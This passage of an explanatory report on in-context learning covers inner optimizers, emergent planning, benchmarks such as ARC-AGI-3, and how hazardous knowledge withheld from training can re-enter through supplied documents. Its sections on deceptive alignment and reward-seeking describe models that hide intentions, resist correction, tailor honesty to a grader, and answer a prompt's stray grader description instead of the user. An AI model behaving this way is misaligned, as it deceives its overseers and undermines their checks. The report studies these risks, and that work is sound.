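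Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a "concrete toy model" of an inner optimizer. They used sequences of continuous numbers, which lack the layered structure of language, and they write that more work is needed to characterise the phenomenon outside such controlled settings.

### Predicting the world and acting on it

The two groups use the same word for different things. Von Oswald and colleagues found a procedure that lowers prediction error within a single context. The main danger Hubinger and colleagues describe comes from a system that selects actions to bring about outcomes in the world. The parcel depot from the earlier example, which accepts only correctly labelled parcels, can illustrate both:

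| Step | Lowering prediction error | Bringing about an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Possible rules for what the depot accepts | Possible actions, such as relabelling a parcel |
| Score | How well each rule fits the depot's past decisions | How many parcels would get through |
| Use of the best option | Predict the next decision | Carry out the action |
| Benefit of interfering with the depot | None, since past decisions are fixed | Possibly large |

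The bottom row matters most for safety. A learner that fits a rule to past decisions cannot improve the fit by tampering with the depot's scanner, because tampering is not among its options and its score does not depend on later events. A system with the goal of getting parcels delivered could have a reason to tamper, if it can predict the effect and has a way to do it.

It is doubtful whether the error-reducing procedure even meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. A program can calculate the best-fitting matrix directly, without comparing candidates, and a network that approximates this calculation need not represent the squared error anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

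Several safety arguments depend only on a model's ability to learn from context, so they hold even if the model has no goals. It may gain abilities after release that its tests did not cover, a user may teach it a harmful procedure, and it may learn the wrong rule from a misleading document.

Arguments that a model will resist correction, hide its intentions or gather influence apply only to systems that select actions for their outcomes. Deceptive alignment, the most extreme case Hubinger and colleagues describe, also requires the system to have an objective of its own, understand what its training rewards, and behave well because it expects this to serve its objective later. A rule-fitting procedure whose score covers only one context cannot improve that score by influencing later contexts.

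In-context learning can still make a bad aim more dangerous, even when it did not create that aim. An agent that already has an aim will pursue it more effectively if it can learn the depot's rule on the spot.

### Search and look-ahead inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues expected varied environments to favour networks that search. They gave a simple model of the trade-off, in which training has an amount $P$ of optimization to spend and the environment contains $N$ situations, each needing different behaviour. Producing a network that can do an amount $x$ of its own searching costs $f(x)$. Training spends the rest on ready-made habits, divided among the situations, so the total effort available in each situation is

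$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x = 5$, so search supplies 5 and habits supply 997.5. With 100 situations, search supplies 50 and habits supply 75. With 200, search supplies 100 and habits supply nothing. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions" and add that training by small steps might never produce a network that searches if a partly built search procedure is useless.

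Their clearest example of a network that plans was TreeQN, whose designers built the planning in. Researchers have since found look-ahead that arose in training. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, running it without its usual search program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

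Thomas Bush and colleagues went further in 2025 with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner. They used probes to find the routes it planned for the boxes, which it formed and revised before moving. When they altered these plans, the agent's actions changed accordingly. This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an inner optimizer.

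The evidence for language models is about shorter plans. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming couplets, often had candidate rhymes active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or substituted another, the model wrote a different line that led to the new ending.

These experiments show that training can produce look-ahead that nobody designed. The look-ahead did not come with an unexpected objective in any of them. The networks planned to win at chess, place boxes or complete a rhyme. Current reasoning models can also compare plans in the text they write before answering, so they might be able to plan even without hidden search.

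### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varied training appears to favour general ways of learning. When Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on a few rules, the models chose among those rules, but models trained on tens of thousands of rules learned to fit new ones. Varied training may also favour the general motive of seeking reward.

In reinforcement learning, a program or model called a grader scores each attempt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

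Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Most arguments about these changes are still qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them using measurements.

Variety in training tasks might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. About 100 updates would reinforce a habit that helps with only one kind. The strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do that" may help with every kind, in which case all 1,000 would reinforce it. With 100 kinds of task, this advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. However, general competence and a sincere effort to follow instructions would also benefit,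 so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over them.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, develops this hypothesis in a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is rare at the start can dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor.

Related work borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level $\bar z$ is

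$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies the frequency of a response, and $\bar w$ is its average. If half of a model's responses show a trait, and training multiplies their frequency by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), traits that went along with high reward became more common even though the reward was for something else. A trait that no response displayed could neither grow nor shrink. Reward-seeking therefore has to appear at least occasionally before training can reinforce it.

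Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in a real model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used the style:

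$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, authority against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, authority for})$$

If the copies used it 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. It is important that the grader and the other authority disagree, because a model that had learned only what its grader liked might assume users liked it too.

The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general. Honesty followed a similar pattern in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

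The researchers tested the measure on an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one coding style, the gap rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the altered one. They also used the measure to identify which authority each of three other models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

This is good evidence that one run of reinforcement learning made one model more sensitive to its grader. It does not test the claim about variety, because the researchers compared earlier and later stages of the same run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The evidence linking variety to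 reward-seeking so far comes mainly from a toy model.

Højmark and colleagues give an example of such a motive combining with in-context learning. They asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It learned from the context what the grader rewarded, but its tendency to act on that information came from training.

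### Why learning ability is weak evidence of goals

Even if learning ability and reward-seeking had a shared cause, the first would not be a sign of the second. The transformers that learned new regression rules had no actions to choose between and no grader to reason about. They did the same job as a least-squares routine in a spreadsheet, which nobody thinks has goals.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but wrote that it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for one. They also showed that behaviour can fail to reveal which objective a system has. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light.

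Behaviour that looks like reward-seeking has the same ambiguity. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 experiments, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. He gives the example of a game-playing model that spun a boat in circles for points. The model was reward hacking but could not have been seeking reward, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might behave as intended and decline to cheat on a programming test, but only because it expects the grader to notice, so it would lose that reason if there were no grader.

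A model may also have no single goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts activate and that selection strengthens or weakens. On this view, a model could seek reward when it recognises a graded coding task and behave differently in conversation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks, so a developer with evidence only for the group as a whole would not know which risk to prepare for.

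Strong learners could still have dangerous goals. A user can supply a goal in the prompt, and reinforcement learning can instil one. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network trained to predict people might have to reproduce something like human judgement, including motives. Developers cannot yet reliably steer how models acquire goals. Puria (2026) points out in *Puria's Shortform* that a change in training meant to attach a behaviour to a harmless motive might strengthen a harmful one instead, and that researchers cannot tell in advance which will happen.

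An assessor therefore has to test for goals separately from learning ability. The number of examples a model needs to learn a rule doesn't establish whether it would falsify a report to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues' method is useful because it changes what a model believes about its grader and measures whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

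## Learning new rules and facts from supplied text

Most experiments on in-context learning use rules short enough to state in a sentence, such as which label goes with which kind of film review. In practice, people give a model a manual, a set of regulations or a table of measurements and expect it to work from that material. A model that does this well can gain a lot of knowledge after release, including knowledge that its developer kept out of training.

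### Tencent's context-learning benchmark

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, measured how well models learn from such material. They call this ability "context learning" to distinguish it from picking up a pattern from a few examples, but it is also a form of in-context learning. Their benchmark, published that February, has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Specialists wrote the material, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

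To stop models from answering from memory, the specialists invented some of the content, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, and altered some, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. The rest was obscure or very recent, such as manuals for newly released products. Each context contains all the information the task requires, so the model doesn't have to search. The input for a task averages about 10,000 tokens and can reach 65,000.

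Each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer counts as a solution only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Human annotators checked 100 of its gradings and found more than 90% of them correct.

GPT-5.1 was also the best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of tasks with the context. Without the context, it solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks. The gain of about 23 percentage points is strong evidence that the model used information from the text that it did not already have. The contexts also contain instructions, such as the required format, so the gain does not come only from new knowledge. Without those instructions, a model could fail a task even on a subject it knew well.

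Dou and colleagues write that the knowledge in these tasks is new, but the model already has the ability to reason with it. The same was true of the experiments with invented labels and regression rules, but these tasks have much richer content, since a model may have to learn a body of law and apply it to a dispute.

The ten models averaged 17.2%, all with extended reasoning switched on. The scores by type of material were as follows:

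| Material | Example of a task | Average input, in tokens | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Decide a case under a fictional country's laws | 8,300 | 18% | 25% |
| Rule system | Analyse a position in an invented game | 12,200 | 17% | 24% |
| Procedure | Troubleshoot a product from its manual | 8,500 | 19% | 24% |
| Data or simulation | Find the law behind a set of measurements | 16,700 | 12% | 18% |

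Dou and colleagues conclude that finding laws in data is harder than applying rules that the text states. However, the strongest models seem reasonably good at inferring a law from experiments, which the average for the law-finding category hides. On experimental data, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1%, well above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%, compared with 21.1% overall. The category's low scores came from observational records, where GPT-5.1 scored only 16.8%, and simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. Inputs in this category were also the longest on average, which probably lowered the scores.

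### Where the models failed

Models often overlooked part of the text or misapplied it. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something relevant in the context, 62% used the context incorrectly and 35% broke a formatting rule. Many answers had more than one fault. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore less of the context, but misuse was about equally common in strong and weak models.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the documentation for a fictional drone-delivery system. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that did not exist. The model correctly refused and offered an alternative, but it left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria.

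Performance also depended on the form of the knowledge. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying explicit legal and regulatory provisions, but most solved fewer than 15% of those based on an unfamiliar mathematical formalism. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000, where GPT-5.1 scored highest at 16.2%. Difficulty in handling long text is not the only reason for this decline, since longer contexts also tend to contain more to learn.

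All-or-nothing scoring hides partial success here, as it did in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time would solve only about 24% of tasks. A near miss can still matter for safety, because a mostly correct explanation can help someone who can spot the mistakes.

There is also no human score for comparison. Dou and colleagues point out that the specialists who wrote the material could not be fair test subjects, and that other people might lack the necessary background. It is therefore unclear how well a capable person would do with the same documents and limited time.

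All ten models date from 2025 and have been superseded. Newer models probably do better, though not always, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, less than its predecessor. Dou and colleagues consider long-context reasoning and instruction following necessary for this kind of learning but not sufficient, and both have improved. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), gives November 2026 results for Tencent's new Hy4 model on SuperCLUE, a set of tests in Chinese. Hy4 scored 88.86 on very long contexts, about 41 points more than its preview version, and 50 on following instructions exactly, about 19 points more. The 2025 results are therefore best read as a lower bound on what current models can learn from a document.

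Real material is often less tidy. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion benchmark of 405 tasks from the same team. It replaces well-organised reference material with everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's activities.

### Letting a model study the text first

A low score could mean that a model can't learn from a document, or that it got too little out of a single reading. In *From Context to Skills* (April 2026), Si, Zhao and colleagues tested the second possibility with a method called Ctx2Skill. Before receiving any of the test tasks, a model studies a document and writes notes on the document's rules and procedures, which the researchers call "skills". Software then puts these notes in the prompt with the original document.

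The study period has five rounds, each with four steps:

1. One copy of the model reads the document and writes five practice tasks, with criteria for grading them.
2. A second copy attempts the tasks with the help of the notes written so far.
3. GPT-5.1 grades the attempts, again requiring every criterion to be met.
4. Further copies examine the failed attempts, work out what the notes lack and add it. They also use the successful attempts to write advice on setting harder tasks for the next round.

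No person writes the practice tasks, answers or notes, and the weights never change. One weakness is that the practice tasks become increasingly extreme and the notes too specialised. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% on the benchmark with notes from the first round and 14.7% with notes from the fifth.

Si and colleagues therefore save the notes from every round and choose between them at the end. They collect the hardest failed task and the easiest solved task from each round, and have the model attempt all of these again with each version of the notes. They keep the version with the highest product $h \times e$, where $h$ is the success rate on the hard tasks and $e$ the success rate on the easy ones. A version with a 50% success rate on both groups scores 0.25, while one with 80% on the hard tasks and 20% on the easy ones scores 0.16. Choosing notes this way separately for each document raised GPT-4.1's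 score to 16.5%.

The full method improved all three models on which Si and colleagues tried it:

| Model | No notes | Notes from a single reading | Notes from Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.1 starts lower here than in Dou and colleagues' results because Si and colleagues used its default reasoning effort instead of the highest.

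The notes might have helped only because they contained generally useful advice, such as checking the required format. To test this, Si and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the notes for a randomly chosen document on a different kind of subject, while leaving the correct document in the prompt. If the benefit came from general advice, these mismatched notes should have worked about as well.

| Material | No notes | Mismatched notes | Matching notes |
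|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 10.6% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Rule system | 14.8% | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| Procedure | 10.4% | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Data or simulation | 4.6% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| All tasks | 11.1% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Mismatched notes raised the overall score by 1.4 points and matching notes by 5.4, so about three quarters of the gain depended on having notes about the right document. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because notes about the wrong document can mislead as well as help, and on rule systems they lowered the score. Si and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the gap between matching and mismatched notes is about 76 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance.

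GPT-5.1 graded both the practice tasks and the benchmark, so the notes could also have been tailored to how it grades. This is unlikely, because when GPT-5.2 graded its own practice tasks, its final score was 21.2%, almost the same as before. Si and colleagues also checked whether the practice tasks duplicated the test. None of the roughly 12,500 tasks written by GPT-5.1 shared a run of 50 words with a test task on the same document. This rules out copying, but the check would have missed reworded test tasks.

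The notes are based entirely on a document already in the model's prompt, so the improvement comes from working through that document. A model's first attempt after one reading understates what it can learn from the document. In one example, the rulebook took up less than half of a long collection of documents. GPT-5.1 met 5 of 15 criteria without notes and all 15 with them. The gain came partly from following rules about headings and signatures and partly from applying the rulebook correctly.

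Studying a document this way is also cheap. All the experiments, including exploratory runs, cost about $30,000, or about $60 for each of the 500 contexts. An agent program could run the same loop on a document it had found and save the notes for later. In these experiments, however, the researchers, not the models, chose the documents and designed the loop.

### Hazardous knowledge left out of training

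Some developers try to make a model safer by removing documents on dangerous subjects from its training data. Others use unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. Both methods change what the weights contain, but a user or a search tool can put the missing knowledge in the prompt.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how much filtering achieves. Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless flagged documents during the last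 stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on public biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the most demanding format, where the models could not compare the possible answers, they scored at about chance. They showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within several hundred steps.

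The researchers then tested whether the models could use the filtered knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. They had a model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The models answered the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it. A model can provide harmful information without having learned it in training, a point O'Brien and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

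Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, did block this route. It is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject. Models trained this way resisted answering the questions correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt, but fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the protection. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better against several kinds of attack than either did alone. All of the defences failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

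The experiment is convincing for short passages that contain the answer. It provides little evidence about longer work, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. Many tasks in Tencent's context-learning benchmark are closer to what a dangerous project might involve, such as following a long procedure without missing a requirement, and even the best models failed most of them. But those models had normal training data, and the tasks were harmless. Neither study tested a filtered model on a long procedure that depended on supplied documents.

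A filtered model might do worse on such a task than the benchmark scores suggest, because understanding a technical document requires background knowledge, and a broad filter removes some of that too. But a leading commercial model is far more capable than the small models in the filtering experiment, and could perhaps work out or look up much of the background.

### When the missing knowledge is hard to find or use

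Filtering can still reduce the risk if the missing knowledge is hard to obtain or hard to apply. Someone who wants help from a filtered model has to find the right documents, and the model then has to use them correctly:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{documents found}) \times P(\text{correct use} \mid \text{documents found})$$

Suppose an unfiltered model would succeed from memory in 60% of attempts. With a filtered model, the user finds the right documents half the time, and the model then uses them correctly in 40% of cases. The chance of success is now 20%, so the filter has removed two thirds of the risk. If a better method of studying documents raises correct use to 80%, the chance of success doubles to 40%, even though the filter and the weights haven't changed. If the documents are also the first result of a web search, the chance rises to 80%, which is above the unfiltered model's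 60%, so the filter gives no protection.

Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is secret, scattered over many sources or never written down. Finding scattered knowledge requires some idea of what to look for, which an unfiltered model could provide and a filtered one may not. Even with a search tool, an agent built on a filtered model may not recognise the important document. Most of this difficulty is removed if someone has already collected the material in a clear manual.

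O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little danger when the information is easy to find, because a person could use the same tool directly. This is reasonable for simple facts, but less convincing for texts that a person could find and not understand, where the model's explanation might be the main help. Their test did not cover such texts, since it used passages that non-experts could already follow.

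The protection that comes from models' difficulty in using documents will also change over time. The 2025 models did badly with long documents, but Ctx2Skill improved their scores without further training, and newer models handle long texts better. A developer who measures a filter's effect on one model cannot assume it will work as well on the next.

Filtering also helps a company that runs a model on its own servers. If the weights lack the hazardous knowledge, that knowledge has to enter through the context as text, where the company can check for it and block it. The company cannot do this when someone downloads the model and runs it privately.

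The company can also deliberately supply knowledge this way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses in a separate database, which the model could access only when working with trusted users. A medical researcher could then get help that the company withholds from the general public. This would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded it could connect it to their own database.

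## Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it

An agent in an unfamiliar game has to work out the rules by acting and watching what changes, whereas a model learning from a manual is given rules that someone else has already worked out. The agent's own moves therefore produce most of the information it learns from.

Suppose a game shows an agent a container, some paint and a small target picture, with no explanation. The agent presses keys and sees that one turns the container and another dips it in the paint. It infers that the container's position determines where the paint goes. It guesses that the goal is to copy the target picture, plans a series of turns and dips, and revises its theory if the paint lands in the wrong place. The agent's weights stay fixed while it plays, so anything it has learned by the fifth level must be in its context.

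### Games without instructions

The painting game comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a player who sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt says only that this is a game and that the goal is to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

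The designers tried to make the games different from one another and from existing video games. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. Developers can see only 25 of the games, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the agent's score for that level is

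$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

With a baseline of 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. The software stops the run at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

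Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience the agent needed, but not how much computation it used. Measuring experience fits Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

Ten members of the public tried each game, seeing it for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above typical human performance.

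### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs by two slightly later models to find where they went wrong. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth move but never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for Breakout, an old video game about hitting bricks with a ball, and wasted moves on that theory.

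In a third game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be solved despite this mistake, but the second required the real rule, and the model kept its theory until the run ended. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned how the game works. These models could explore and notice local effects, but they were poor at inferring general rules from what they saw and at dropping theories that had failed.

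Scores then rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller models remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

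The scoring makes the rise look steeper than the improvement in play. An agent that needs six times as many actions as the human baseline scores nothing, one that needs four times as many scores 6%, and one that matches the baseline scores 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic tests that gave credit only for perfect answers. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, beat the baseline on 96% of levels in one set of runs. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

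Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This is the full cycle of exploring, inferring, planning and revising. However, comparing these results with the human testers' would be unfair, because the testers had no such tools.

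Astra used experience efficiently but was expensive to run. Its best result cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that private set. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the model carries forward

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and decides what stays in its context. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The provider harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the context gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. These are the scores that ARC Prize reports on the private games:

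| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights and the games were the same in both columns. With the standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned more before each move, apart from the odd result at the bottom. With the provider harness, where the agent keeps what it has worked out and doesn't need to redo it every turn, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

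The last row suggests that preserving private reasoning does not explain the whole gain. If the "none" setting really turns such reasoning off, the provider harness had no reasoning to preserve, but it still added more than 60 points. The rest may come from a fuller record of past play.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had access to its recent moves but not the plans behind them. OpenAI reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so their individual effects are unclear.

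Which harness is fairer is debatable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings open to all of a provider's customers but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. That distinction seems sensible, but it means that scores from different dates are not all comparable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's 100% came from the provider harness.

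The change of harness accounts for less than half of the rise. With the standard harness alone, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. But someone who saw only the 62.7% would have concluded that Astra failed on over a third of the benchmark, when a setting available to ordinary developers brought its score close to perfect.

### A long board game played ten times

Most of the ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of slower learning, based on a card-driven board game about wilderness exploration. Epoch AI chose the game because it needs little visual skill and is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good play. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The score is the number of objectives achieved, such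 as completed missions and notable events, up to a maximum of 21.

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, EBR-bench gives the agent a rulebook, so the agent has to learn how to play well rather than what the rules are. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and a day ends when the deck runs out. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck. A player who ignores these threats to pursue an objective therefore loses time, health and resources at once.

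An agent plays the game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two. Its context fills up several times per playthrough, and each time compaction shortens the context. The agent can also write notes in files, which are its only reliable way to keep specific information.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports the first results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives that an expert human achieved. Newer models scored somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

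The agents managed fatigue badly and explored too little. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. At that rate they had about eight rounds a day instead of 15. Each model also played its most-used type of deck in at least half of its learning playthroughs, even though there are 32 broad types and the best can score perhaps twice as much as the worst.

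The researchers then gave the agents a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. Scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. These models evidently had trouble both discovering good strategies and applying them when told. Similarly, the models on Tencent's benchmark often misapplied documents that contained everything they needed.

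### The human baseline and the measure of learning

In July and August, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game from its researchers' personal and professional networks. They played through a text interface that gave them nearly the same information as the agents. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose average performance exceeded the human median.

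Because a model with a high score might have played that well from the start, the researchers introduced a learning score, which is a form of learning gain:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{score after 10 playthroughs} - \text{score with only 2 playthroughs}$$

In the shorter test, the agent knows that both playthroughs count, so it has no reason to use them to experiment. If it achieves 7 objectives there and 12 after the full ten playthroughs, its learning score is 5. Comparing an agent's first and last attempts in the same run would be less reliable, because the agent might deliberately accept low scores early on in order to explore.

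At the end of July, learning scores were zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October, Epoch AI had found that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives when given ten playthroughs instead of two. Other leading models gained two or three. Ou's later analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, includes models from November and identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not among them, so its earlier gain may have depended on the setting.

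The comparison with humans is rough because people cannot forget the game and start again. Epoch AI instead subtracts each participant's score on the first two playthroughs from their score on the last two. Participants knew that the first two did not count, which may have made their improvement look larger, but the researchers found no sign in the records that anyone had played them without seriously trying.

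### The banned card

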